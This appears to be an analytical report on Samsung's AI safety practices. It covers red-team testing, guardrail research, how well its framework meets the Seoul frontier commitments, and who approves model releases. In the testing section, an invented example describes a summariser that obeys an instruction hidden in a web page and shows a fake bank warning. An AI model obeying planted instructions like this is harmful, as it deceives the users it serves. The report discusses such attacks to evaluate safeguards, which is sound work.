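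Samsung publishes no agendas for the AI Strategy Council, so outsiders cannot check the reporting route to the CEO in the same way. Samsung probably uses that route for most AI issues, because the AI Strategy Team takes part in both councils and can take a problem from one to the other. There is also a formal route to the board, but there is no public sign that any AI issue was reported through it, at least until the end of 2025.

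## How does Samsung test a model for safety?

Samsung tests its AI models in two ways. It scores a model on public sets of test prompts and compares the scores with those of other models, and it has testers attack the model in an isolated environment. The AI Safety Framework combines both in a four-phase process. Samsung has not published a pass mark for either test or, as far as is known, any safety results for Gauss.

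### What the process covers

In the framework, Samsung says that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, but the document as a whole is about on-device AI, and many Galaxy features also depend on remote servers. Kim Daehyun, head of Samsung Research's Global AI Center, said in November 2024 that Galaxy AI uses on-device models, cloud models or both, depending on the feature, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "Leading a New Era with AI"*. Read literally, the framework covers only the part of a feature that runs on the phone. Samsung probably tests its server models too, because its website lists the generative AI risks it evaluates without limiting them to devices.

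Samsung checks its training data before there is a model to test. Staff plan what a dataset should contain and assess its risks, monitor its acquisition, verify and record what they received, and then register it. Samsung also says it filters out inappropriate content and aggregates or de-identifies data. These steps remove some problems early, but a model trained on clean data can still do harm, for example by leaving out the word "not" when it summarises a medicine leaflet.

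### The four phases

The process builds on Samsung's security development life cycle, the routine its engineers use to look for weaknesses while they develop a product. The AI Strategy Team manages the process with other departments, though Samsung doesn't say that this team runs any tests itself.

During planning, evaluators and the developers of the model and the surrounding system work out the threat models, which describe who might attack or misuse the system and how. They produce a plan that lists the goals, scope, possible risks and resources for testing. The developers are needed because they know what the system can do, but they also have a reason to prefer a narrow scope. Samsung doesn't say who decides if the evaluators want a wider one.

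During analysis and design, the evaluators assess the model's risks and turn them into test requirements. They then choose the benchmark datasets (public sets of test prompts) and the reference models for comparison. For the red-team tests, they study the security requirements, examine the system and design attacks on it. Samsung attributes all this work to "we", so it is unclear whether the same people design both kinds of test. It names no benchmark or reference model.

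**Evaluation and testing.** Evaluators run the benchmarks on the model and compare it with the reference models. Manual and automated red-team tests run in a separate environment so they can't disrupt the production system. The development teams receive interim reports and give feedback, which Samsung uses to correct "misalignments in the testing goals and results". This could include fixing a test that counted a polite refusal as a harmful answer, but developers could also persuade testers to drop an unfavorable finding. Samsung doesn't say who makes the final decision.

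The **operation and maintenance** phase is mostly about repairs. Once the final validation reports are ready, the evaluation team plans a second assessment to check that the faults are gone. Before that assessment, the development team chooses a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one. Samsung wants the faults fixed "promptly" but gives no deadline, and doesn't say who receives the final reports.

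It is also unclear when this testing happens. Choosing a safer model "to deploy" implies that it comes before release, but the concern about the production system suggests that some of the tested systems are already in use. Samsung also says it evaluates models periodically throughout their life, so it probably tests both before and after release. But it never says that a release must wait for the second assessment.

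### Benchmark scores and attacks

A benchmark measures how often a model fails on a fixed set of prompts. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability. Because every model gets the same prompts, evaluators can compare a new model with an older one or with a competitor's. But developers can see public prompts in advance. If the prompts end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, the score overstates how much the model has improved.

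A red-team tester tries to make the model fail in any way possible and can change tactics after each attempt. One success is enough to show a vulnerability, however many attempts came before it, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the problem. A team that finds nothing may not have tried for long enough. A release rule would therefore need to cover both cases, when testers find a failure and when they find none.

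### An invented example: a summariser

Suppose Samsung wants to ship a feature that summarises messages and web pages on the phone. In this invented example, evaluators give the model 1,000 test prompts, and it produces harmful output on 40 of them. The reference model does so on 20.

The failure rates are 4% and 2%, a gap of 2 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, an evaluator would calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in such a gap:

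√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points

The gap is about 2.6 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons, so the new model is very probably worse on this kind of prompt.

The framework sets no pass mark for deciding whether the model may ship. This model would fail if Samsung required a new model to be no worse than the reference, but it would pass if Samsung allowed harmful output on up to 5% of prompts. A third possible rule would be based on severity, since 40 rude summaries matter less than one that reverses a doctor's instructions.

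The choice of reference model could also change the result. If a weaker reference model failed on 38 prompts, the gap would shrink to 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the summariser would look normal even though it was no safer.

Suppose a red-team tester hides an instruction in a web page, and the summariser obeys it and shows the user a fake bank warning. That result can be interpreted without a standard error. The developers have to decide whether to retrain the model, replace it or accept the risk, and the evaluators then have to test the remedy. If the evaluators reuse the same 1,000 prompts and web page, they may learn only that the developers fixed those particular cases. Samsung doesn't say whether its second assessment uses new tests.

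### The AI Red Team

Samsung announced Gauss at an event on 8 November 2023. Its press release for that day contains the earliest known public mention of the AI Red Team (Samsung, 2023). Samsung says it uses the team to monitor and eliminate security and privacy issues at every stage, from data collection to the output of the finished AI. It also wrote that it "continues to strengthen" this work, which suggests that the team already existed, although the trade publication Verdict reported that Samsung had announced the team's "formation".

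By the time of its 2024 ethics document, Samsung had given the team a wider list of generative AI risks. Samsung doesn't define these risks, so the explanations here are only their likely meanings.

- Inducing model malfunctions: making the AI misbehave, for instance with hidden instructions.
- Misuse of generated results: using the output to deceive or harm someone.
- Leakage of personal information: revealing private details from the training data or from a user's files.
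- Harmful content: for example, abusive text or images.
- Bias: treating groups of people unfairly.
- Dangerous information: for example, instructions for making a weapon.

Samsung's website lists the same six risks as of June 2026. Both versions present them as examples, so the full list may be longer. None of the six clearly covers harm from an AI system's own actions, such as unlocking a door at the wrong moment, although "malfunctions" might.

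In 2024, Samsung assigned all six to the Red Team. On its 2026 website, Samsung assigns them to the wider "diagnostic processes" that include the team, so other staff may now test some of them.

No public document shows whether the Red Team belongs to Samsung Research or only works with it. Samsung Research led the forum day at which Samsung mentioned the team, but the press release attributes the team's work to Samsung in general. Samsung Research had a Security & Privacy Team in September 2024, when its executive Kim Tae-su spoke at a Samsung security forum, according to Asia Business Daily. The Red Team could plausibly be part of that team, since Samsung's AI testing grew out of the company's security process, but no direct evidence links the two.

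If the Red Team tests Gauss, it must at least work with Samsung Research, which develops the model, because developers take part in the planning phase. If the Red Team is also part of Samsung Research, Janghyun Yoon is the boss of both the people who attack Gauss and the people who build it.

Samsung has not published the Red Team's size, leader or findings. The "evaluation team" in the framework may be the Red Team, or Samsung may have separate groups for benchmarks and attacks.

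### Samsung's research on guardrails

Samsung's overseas research centres have published more technical detail than the company gives about its internal tests. Some of their work is on guardrails, filters that check a user's request or a model's answer and flag anything harmful. A guardrail is often a language model itself, and a phone may not have enough memory for two models.

In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues at Samsung R&D Institute UK proposed a way around this by using one model both for chatting and for checking. They published the method in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

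A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The researchers leave each original matrix W unchanged and train two much smaller matrices, A and B, for some parts of the model. To check text for harm, the system uses W + (α/r)AB, where r sets the size of the small matrices and α is a scaling constant. It also switches to a separate output layer that produces a harm score instead of predicting the next word. To chat, it turns the additions off, which restores the original model exactly, so the guardrail can't make the chat answers worse.

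The method saves a lot of memory. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 32, as in the paper, A and B together hold about 262,000. For a chat model with 1 billion parameters, the whole guardrail adds about 3 million parameters, while a separate guard model of similar size adds 1 billion. The phone still has to run the text through the model a second time, so the method saves much more memory than computing time.

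Elesedy and colleagues trained the guardrail on BeaverTails, about 30,000 prompts and answers that people had labelled for harm. They then tested it on held-out BeaverTails examples and on two datasets it had not been trained on. The table compares their smallest version with LLaMA Guard 3-1B, a separate guard model from Meta.

| Test data | Guardrail | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
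|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | LoRA-Guard | 85% | 16% |
| BeaverTails | LLaMA Guard | 49% | 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | LoRA-Guard | 54% | 52% |
| OpenAI Moderation | LLaMA Guard | 80% | 34% |
| ToxicChat | LoRA-Guard | 38% | 7% |
| ToxicChat | LLaMA Guard | 25% | 11% |

LoRA-Guard did well on the kind of data it had trained on, although it raised more false alarms than Meta's LLaMA Guard. On the OpenAI data, it flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones, which would make it useless at that setting. But the 52% figure may be a mistake, because combined with the paper's other figures, it implies that about 81% of the prompts were harmful, while the figures for LLaMA Guard on the same dataset imply about 61%. On ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot, both guardrails missed most of the harmful items.

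The method has limits that would matter to Samsung. It requires access to the chat model's weights, so Samsung could use it with Gauss but not with a Google model that it can reach only through a server. Adding a new category of harm requires retraining. Elesedy and colleagues also advise caution about using one general guardrail across cultures, which is relevant to Samsung because it sells phones almost everywhere.

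Two researchers at Samsung's institute in Bengaluru and six at an Indian university built a newer guardrail. *Efficient LoRA-Based Guardrail Models for Safe LLM Deployment on Consumer GPUs* (Ahamed, Ravindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adapted Falcon-1B, a small open model, to sort prompts into one safe and four unsafe categories. They used about 12,000 prompts, including 500 jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and kept 10% for the final test. The guardrail classified 98.4% of the test prompts correctly and let 1.57% of the unsafe ones through.

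These numbers look much better than LoRA-Guard's, but Ahamed and colleagues report them only for prompts from the same collection they used for training, a kind of test on which LoRA-Guard also did well. The final test probably included only about 50 jailbreaks, and the paper gives no separate score for them. It describes the false alarm rate as "very low" but gives no number. The average check took 131.9 milliseconds on a PC graphics card, which is weak evidence of speed on a phone.

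Neither paper says that a Samsung product uses its guardrail, and there is no other public evidence that one does. A third guardrail, SGuard, comes from Samsung SDS, not Samsung Electronics, and builds on an IBM model, according to *SGuard-ContentFilter-2B-v1* (2025), a page from Featherless, which hosts SGuard. Samsung SDS is a separate company in the Samsung group.

### Testing the compressed model

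Developers usually fit a model on a phone by storing its weights less precisely, a form of compression called quantization. Quantization can change how safely the model behaves. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which is not a Samsung paper, includes tests with Korean versions of prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Google's Gemma-7B gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time before quantization and 46.6% of the time after being quantized with one common method. Results varied by nearly 4 percentage points between runs of the quantized model, so part of the increase may be noise.

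Meta's Llama-3.1-8B seemed to improve under a different method, with unsafe answers falling from 26.3% to 22.4%. But its safe answers also fell, from 15.2% to 9.6%, and the share of invalid answers rose to two thirds. In the most extreme case, a third method made 99.7% of Gemma's answers invalid. None of its answers were unsafe as a result, so an evaluator who counted only unsafe answers would have ranked it as the safest model.

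*LiteLMGuard* (2025), also from outside Samsung, describes a guardrail for compressed models that runs on phones. Its developers timed it on three handsets, including a Samsung S21. They found that a few small models answered harmful requests on the device without a jailbreak, and that others did so with one.

Samsung would therefore need to test the compressed version of a model in each language it supports, and count useless answers as well as unsafe ones. In the framework, Samsung refers only to the "target AI model", which could mean the version on the phone or the larger one its researchers started from.

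## Does Samsung's safety framework meet the commitments it signed in Seoul?

Samsung's AI Safety Framework partly meets five of the eight Frontier AI Safety Commitments and fully meets none. It omits the other three, which call for thresholds for intolerable risk, a promise not to develop or deploy a model above them, and an explanation of what part outsiders play. Samsung has a reasonable defence, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI and its models probably fall short of that. But Samsung doesn't make this argument in the framework, and it had promised a document focused on severe risks.

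### What Samsung signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's archived copy of the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Samsung Electronics among the 16 original signatories. The official list, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), grew to 20 with its last additions on 7 February 2025. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke to the summit by video on 21 May 2024 and called responsible use of AI essential, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

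The eight commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Each signatory agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Under the eight commitments, companies promise to do the following.

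1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before deployment, and consider results from outside evaluators where appropriate.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
3. Explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
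4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and research.
6. Keep to the first five commitments, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share such details with trusted bodies such as their home government, which for Samsung is South Korea's.
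8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that pair a capability threshold with a response the company chooses in advance. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, it will withhold the model until the safeguards work. The company makes this decision before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect.

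The commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them. Wilhelm (2025) notes in *AI Policy Corner*, an explainer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that this worries some experts. He adds that the Paris summit focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, so a company that arrived with a framework that lacked detail probably faced few difficult questions.

### The framework compared with the eight commitments

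The quotations in this table come from the five-page framework that Samsung published in February 2025.

| Commitment | Deciding words in the framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment | "Each AI model undergoes a safety assessment", covering "toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability" | Partly met |
| 2. Thresholds | None. The nearest are "compare it with reference models" | Absent |
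| 3. Safeguards | The development team "adopts the most appropriate one" | Partly met |
| 4. Response above a threshold | None. The nearest are "selecting a more safe model to deploy" | Absent |
| 5. Continued investment | "updates processes in response to applicable laws and regulations" | Partly met |
| 6. Roles and resources | "established an operational team" | Partly met |
| 7. Public transparency | "final validation reports", which Samsung does not publish | Partly met |
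| 8. Part played by outsiders | None. Samsung refers to "internal review" and "our evaluation team" | Absent |

Samsung comes closest to meeting the commitments on risk assessment. It tests each model and repeats the tests during the model's life. But the risks listed in its framework are mostly those of an unreliable or offensive assistant. The framework covers attacks on Samsung's own models, but not the use of a model to attack someone else, for instance by having it write malware. Samsung's website does list "dangerous information" among the risks it evaluates, so its testers may look for some severe harms that the framework leaves out.

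A comparison with a reference model can't replace a threshold, because if both models could explain how to make a nerve agent, the comparison would show no difference. Some companies with fuller frameworks have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could let their standards slip together.

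The missing thresholds also weaken the promise on safeguards. Without a limit on acceptable risk, the "most appropriate" remedy could be the cheapest one that improves the score. Samsung mentions steps to secure its training data, but none to protect model weights from theft.

Samsung's framework gives the development team the option of selecting a safer model, but Samsung doesn't say what happens if none exists. A generous reader could still take this option as a promise to withhold dangerous models. Samsung is unlikely to have overlooked the issue, since the UK government put the promise not to develop or deploy such models near the top of its press release.

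Rating the commitment to continued investment as "partly met" is generous, because any company has to change its processes when the law changes. Samsung does more than this outside the framework, through guardrail research and work on an international standards committee, but it doesn't commit to continuing either.

Samsung names the AI Strategy Team but no responsible executive, and it doesn't promise any staff or money. It also can't fully meet the commitment on roles and resources without thresholds, because that commitment includes keeping the first five commitments.

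Samsung has been somewhat transparent. It has published the framework and, in January 2026, a short summary of its training data, but no test results. The commitments' exception for commercial secrets could justify leaving out some details, but probably not every result. Samsung may have told the South Korean government more, as the commitments allow.

The commitment on outsiders is the easiest to meet. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so Samsung could have met it with one sentence saying that none are. Samsung mentions some outside involvement on its website, including a certificate for its appliance business, but doesn't connect this with the assessments in the framework.

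Besides the eight commitments, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming, incentives for outsiders to find and report faults, and public reports on what each model can do and where it is unsuitable. In the framework, Samsung describes red-teaming but does not mention outside testers, and it uses model cards but does not promise to publish them.

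### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Samsung says it has met a different set of commitments, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. On its AI ethics page, last updated on 26 June 2026, it says it joined the pledge in May 2024 and "fulfilled its commitments" in February 2025, including by announcing the framework. The page doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Fourteen companies announced the pledge on 22 May 2024 at a side event of the summit, as The Korea Times reported, and Cisco joined in August. The full text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). On safety, the companies promise internal policies to identify and evaluate risks, use internal test results, consider external ones "where appropriate", and monitor and respond to safety incidents. Much of the rest concerns support for start-ups, training for AI workers and wider access to AI. The pledge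 sets no thresholds or deadline, and it does not require companies to halt a model or publish a framework.

The framework does much better by this standard. Samsung identifies risks, evaluates them and uses the results to fix its models. The main gap is that the framework doesn't describe how Samsung responds when a released model harms someone, although Samsung's website describes alerts for bias.

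The pledge probably isn't why Samsung published the framework, though. Only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments required a published framework by the Paris summit, and Samsung published its framework that month. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Samsung's document as a response to those commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, last updated December 2025). So Samsung seems to have written the document for the commitments and then counted it towards the less strict pledge. Whoever wrote the web page may simply have confused the two, since Samsung signed them a day apart in the same city.

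It is fairer to say that Samsung has done much of what it promised in the pledge of 22 May, but less of what it promised a day earlier in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, than that it has kept its Seoul promises in full, as a reader of the page would reasonably conclude. The pledge doesn't replace the Commitments. In it, the companies "recognize" them, among other documents, and promise to work towards responsible AI development "in line with these initiatives".

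### Are Samsung's models frontier models?

Samsung's best defence is that the eight commitments cover only models that match the most advanced ones, so they would not apply if Samsung has no such model. A Gauss model small enough to run on a phone is very unlikely to give a terrorist help that larger models or a search engine couldn't. Samsung could write a threshold for catastrophic harm, but the model would fall far below it, and the paperwork might distract testers from more likely harms, such as wrong medical answers.

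Samsung's own behaviour supports this view. When it launched Gauss2 in 2024, it claimed only to beat leading open-source models. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung allowed employees of the DX Division to use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude in June 2026. Samsung had largely restricted outside AI services because of data security and relied on Gauss, but The Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung launches groupwide AI transformation* (2026) reports that Gauss failed to win over employees. Some reportedly moved work files to their own phones to use other companies' models. This suggests that Gauss was not one of the best models in the world, although staff preferences don't measure capability.

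The definition limits the commitments to frontier AI, so a company without frontier models needed no separate exemption. This weakens the argument of critics who could object that Samsung signed without stating any reservation.

The reply is stronger for the promise to publish. Samsung didn't have to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Other Korean companies, including LG AI Research, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom, joined only the business pledge. By signing both, Samsung accepted a deadline for a framework on severe risks, and the natural reading is that every signatory owed one. Naver, another Korean signatory, published a framework that covers loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. On a strict reading, one could still argue that a company with no frontier model had nothing to report.

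Critics can also point out that Samsung makes larger models than the ones on its phones, such as Gauss2 Supreme. Business Standard's *Samsung bets on hybrid AI, open ties to strengthen built-in security* reports that the company uses cloud-based AI when a feature needs more speed or scale. This is a good objection to a framework about on-device AI, but it doesn't prove that Samsung has a frontier model, because a large server model can still be well behind the best. Samsung hasn't published the capability tests that would show whether it has one.

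Galaxy phones also use Google's models. The commitments cover frontier "systems" as well as models, and a phone assistant that uses a frontier model could arguably count as such a system. But the signatories made promises about "their" systems, and Google has signed the same commitments and published its own framework. It would make sense for Google to assess what the model can do and for Samsung to assess what happens when the model can also read messages or control a door lock. Neither the commitments nor Samsung's framework divides the work this way.

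The commitments also let a company define thresholds by the setting in which it uses a model, so they don't have to be about weapons. Samsung could set one for a health feature that misses a certain share of emergencies, or for a home robot that ignores a command to stop. Such thresholds might affect real products.

A company below the frontier can also say so in its framework. Magic, an AI coding company, describes illustrative danger levels and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. METR has drafted an example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which it mentions in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of published frameworks. Samsung could have explained in a page why its models are not frontier models, how it knows, and what would change that assessment.

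So the definition probably exempts Samsung from applying catastrophic-risk thresholds to its phone models, and perhaps to all of Gauss. Samsung should still have explained this in its published framework, which doesn't mention whether the thresholds apply.

### A signatory with thresholds

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is a useful comparison because its framework has explicit thresholds. According to the framework text METR quotes, G42 monitors two dangerous capabilities, help with biological threats and help with cyberattacks. One biological example is a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 requires stronger safeguards and adds a more advanced threshold to the framework. G42 also has conditions for halting development and deployment, and promises an annual external review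 of the framework.

If evaluators at G42 found that a model could help a beginner in this way, the finding would cross a written threshold and trigger measures the company had already described. At Samsung, the same finding would go into a report, and the development team would decide what to do about it. Samsung might well make the same decision as G42, but outsiders couldn't predict its decision from the framework or show afterwards that Samsung had broken a rule.

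G42's thresholds are still vague. They apply when a model's capabilities "could facilitate" a threat, wording so broad that it might cover a good biology textbook. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 only 18% for risk analysis and evaluation and 24% overall, which was still the third-highest overall score among the 12 companies they assessed. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, so the score may not be fully independent.

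### What outside assessors have found

Most outside assessors have treated Samsung separately instead of scoring it. METR lists 12 companies with published policies on severe risks and six signatories that haven't published one, and Samsung is in neither group. METR notes separately that Samsung has published "an on-device AI Safety Framework", and beside this that IBM has only summarised its existing practices. In its analysis of common elements, METR checked the same 12 policies for nine features but mentioned Samsung's framework only in a footnote.

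That analysis suggests that a lack of thresholds wasn't enough on its own to exclude Samsung. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine. It counts Cohere's policy, which has no thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Like Samsung, Cohere concentrates on its own customers, although it also covers malware and child sexual exploitation. METR doesn't explain how it decided which policies to count, and Samsung could fairly complain that its framework differs only slightly from Cohere's.

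Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed assessment. They scored each of the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scale for each criterion runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

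The paper does not score Samsung or list it among the six signatories that failed to publish a framework. Samsung would probably have scored near the bottom, since Naver received 10% even though its framework includes conditions for halting deployment, which Samsung's lacks. But Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did. Samsung could be a company that tests carefully but would score badly because its document is short.

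Samsung's weakness on thresholds is also common, as all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Samsung falls short of the group, which is also far from what the researchers want.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded companies on their follow-through shortly after the Paris deadline. It found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The group's press release doesn't give Samsung's grade, but Samsung is very likely among the ten because its framework has no thresholds.

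*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the harshest verdict, counting eight of the 20 signatories as failing to honour their commitment to publish. It doesn't name all eight, but if 12 companies have published, Samsung must be one of the others. This yes-or-no count treats Samsung's framework as equal to publishing nothing, which seems too harsh, since Samsung did describe a testing process and name the team that manages it.

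### Has Samsung revised the framework?

There is no public sign that Samsung has revised the framework since February 2025. Copies from February and November 2025 open with the same text. In June 2026, Samsung's AI ethics page still linked to the framework and mentioned only its original announcement. The document has no date, version number or list of changes, so Samsung could have made small edits without anyone noticing.

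Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signatories that change their approach should publicly explain why. Other signatories make revisions easier to follow than Samsung does. By December 2025, OpenAI was on the second version of its framework and Google DeepMind on the third, and both promise to review theirs at least once a year. Samsung promises only to update its processes when laws and regulations change.

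More revisions don't necessarily mean better safety. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Version numbers at least help outsiders notice when this happens. Samsung's framework has none, so outsiders would need to have saved an old copy to compare with the current one.

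## Who approves the release of Gauss and on-device models?

Samsung has not said who approves the release of an AI model. Its published documents describe who tests a model and who chooses the fix after a failed test, but they name no person or body that can refuse to release it. An internal rule may well assign that decision. For a phone feature, the step most likely to block release is Samsung's ordinary quality check on the whole product. This is an inference, because Samsung wrote its quality rules for products in general and doesn't explain how they apply to AI.

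### Four powers behind a sign-off

Approval to release a model depends on four powers, which a company can give to different people: testing the model, choosing the remedy if it fails, refusing release, and hearing an appeal if the teams disagree.

| Power | Whom Samsung's documents point to | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| To test | The evaluation team and the AI Red Team | Stated |
| To choose the remedy | The development team | Stated |
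| To refuse release | For AI models, nobody; for whole products, the quality reviewers | Stated for products, inferred for AI features |
| To hear an appeal | Possibly the AI Governance Council, then the AI Strategy Council | Inferred |

The power to test models looks fairly secure. In the AI Safety Framework, Samsung says that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, which suggests that developers can't opt out. The AI Strategy Team also checks whether the rest of the company carries out its AI plans, so it could presumably notice if a team skipped the tests. Under the framework, developers fix the problems that testing finds. Samsung was therefore probably writing loosely in 2023, before the framework, when it described using the AI Red Team to "eliminate" security and privacy issues, which would require some authority over the model itself.

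Several of Samsung's AI bodies might have the power to refuse a release, but Samsung doesn't give any of them that power in writing. Samsung's website says the AI Governance Council provides "support, education, and oversight". The Korean ethics document calls the council's process *jache jeomgeom*, or self-inspection, which doesn't establish whether the council can veto a release.

The AI Strategy Team is a better candidate because it manages the "model life cycle", which includes release. But it may manage only the procedure and leave the approval decision to others.

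Samsung's *2025 Business Report*, its annual filing, says the board appoints each CEO to lead a division, so a CEO can presumably stop any product in his own division. But this general authority doesn't show that anyone has to report a failed safety test to him.

Developers can object by giving feedback on the interim reports, but Samsung describes no equivalent for a tester who thinks the company is about to ship an unsafe model. The tester could take the problem to the AI Governance Council, which passes important issues up to the CEO's committee. Samsung says on its website that the committee discusses these issues, but not that it rules on them or that a launch is held until the discussion ends.

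The tester could also use Samsung's whistleblowing channels, which accept anonymous reports at any hour. Samsung counted 1,452 compliance reports and 1,157 ethics reports in 2025 but did not say whether any concerned AI. The Compliance Team investigates actual or suspected violations, so shipping a model that failed a test would have to break a law or a company rule for the team to investigate it. No published rule forbids shipping such a model.

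### Who decides what to do after a failed test

The framework comes closest to describing a release decision in one sentence about remedies. Before the evaluation team's second assessment, the development team considers options such as retraining the model or selecting a safer model to deploy, and "adopts the most appropriate one".

This lets the developers choose the repair and the evaluators check the result again. The division is sensible because the developers know what retraining would cost and what else it might break, while the evaluators have less reason to declare the problem solved. Read literally, the sentence also requires the developers to adopt some remedy, so they can't ignore the report. But a remedy can be as small as an on-screen warning, and the word "appropriate" allows the developers to consider cost and the launch date when choosing one.

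Selecting a safer model to deploy is a technical repair, but it also determines which model the customer gets. It is the only deployment decision that the framework assigns to anyone, and it assigns it to the development team, whose work has just failed. Samsung probably didn't mean this as a rule about release authority, but the framework names nobody above the development team who decides what ships.

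It is also unclear who the development team is. For a phone feature, it could be the researchers who trained the model or the product engineers who built it into an app. Samsung's two examples fit different teams, since researchers can retrain a model, while product engineers are better placed to swap it for another. The decision belongs to Samsung Research if the researchers choose, or to the Business that sells the phone if the product engineers do. The framework refers to "AI model and system developers" in its planning phase, so they may decide together.

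The largest gap is what happens if the model fails again. Suppose a summariser obeys instructions hidden in web pages in one out of ten attempts. The developers add a filter, but in the re-assessment, three weeks before the phone goes on sale, the attack still works in one out of 50.

Samsung could require the evaluators' approval before releasing a feature, and delay the feature or ship the phone without it if they refuse. It could let a senior executive accept the remaining risk in writing, which would at least make one person answerable. Or it could treat the evaluators' report as advice and let the developers go ahead. The published process is compatible with all three. Its stated aim, to "ensure" that the faults have been addressed, fits the first best but doesn't give the evaluators a veto.

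If the model is already in use when the developers choose, someone also needs the power to withdraw it. Samsung doesn't say who has that power either.

### Decisions that Samsung does assign

Samsung is clearer about who makes decisions in other parts of the company. In its 2026 sustainability report, it says the Privacy Steering Committee "decides" on privacy policies and safeguards. The Compliance Team must approve new vendors and contracts as part of an anti-corruption review, and the board must approve outside sponsorships worth 1 billion won or more a year. Samsung has also designated executive-level officers who review security and finalise the protective measures for chip technologies that South Korea protects by law.

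So an outsider can find out who approves a large sponsorship at Samsung but not who approves Gauss. This weakens one innocent explanation for the gap, that Samsung never publishes this sort of detail. It doesn't prove that Samsung cares less about AI safety, since companies have had longer to write rules on bribery and privacy and face well-established laws on both.

### Could privacy reviewers stop an AI feature?

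Samsung uses its Privacy Legal Management System to review the privacy of products and services from planning to discontinuation, and it provided consulting on 8,897 cases through the system in 2025. The system almost certainly covers AI features that use personal data. Samsung's AI ethics page separately describes a process for checking whether AI infringes on personal information at any point from collection to use.

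Samsung's teams sought or received privacy advice in 8,897 cases, but the company doesn't say how many involved AI, how many led to changes or stopped a project, or whether a product team may overrule the reviewer. The Privacy Steering Committee has firmer authority. If it decided that a feature must not send messages to a server, a team that sent them anyway would be defying a company decision.

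Even a strong privacy veto would cover only some of the harm a model can do. It could stop an assistant that reveals one user's messages to another, but it may not cover one that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, since that may not involve misusing personal data.

### Could quality reviewers stop one?

The quality system has the clearest power to refuse release, because only products that meet every criterion may go on sale. The Quality Innovation Committee, which Samsung set up in 2024, heads the system and is chaired by the CEO, according to Samsung's *Customer Safety & Quality*.

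Below the committee, Samsung runs three approval gates, at pre-development, commercialisation and preparation for mass production. Company-wide teams lead the gates, which should make decisions less dependent on the Business that wants to launch the product. At the first gate, Samsung uses "pre-qualification approval" to block risks from new technologies. It later approves production only if the product meets the required quality standards, and it can halt production if faults emerge after the product goes on sale.

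Some evidence suggests that an AI feature could fail this review. An on-device model is a new technology in the ordinary sense, and safety is one of the criteria. Samsung's quality code of conduct also calls for improving the "user AI experience" to the highest quality. The committee's focus on finished products suggests that its chief technology officer is the DX Division's, who also heads Samsung Research. If so, that officer could explain a fault in Gauss to the other members.

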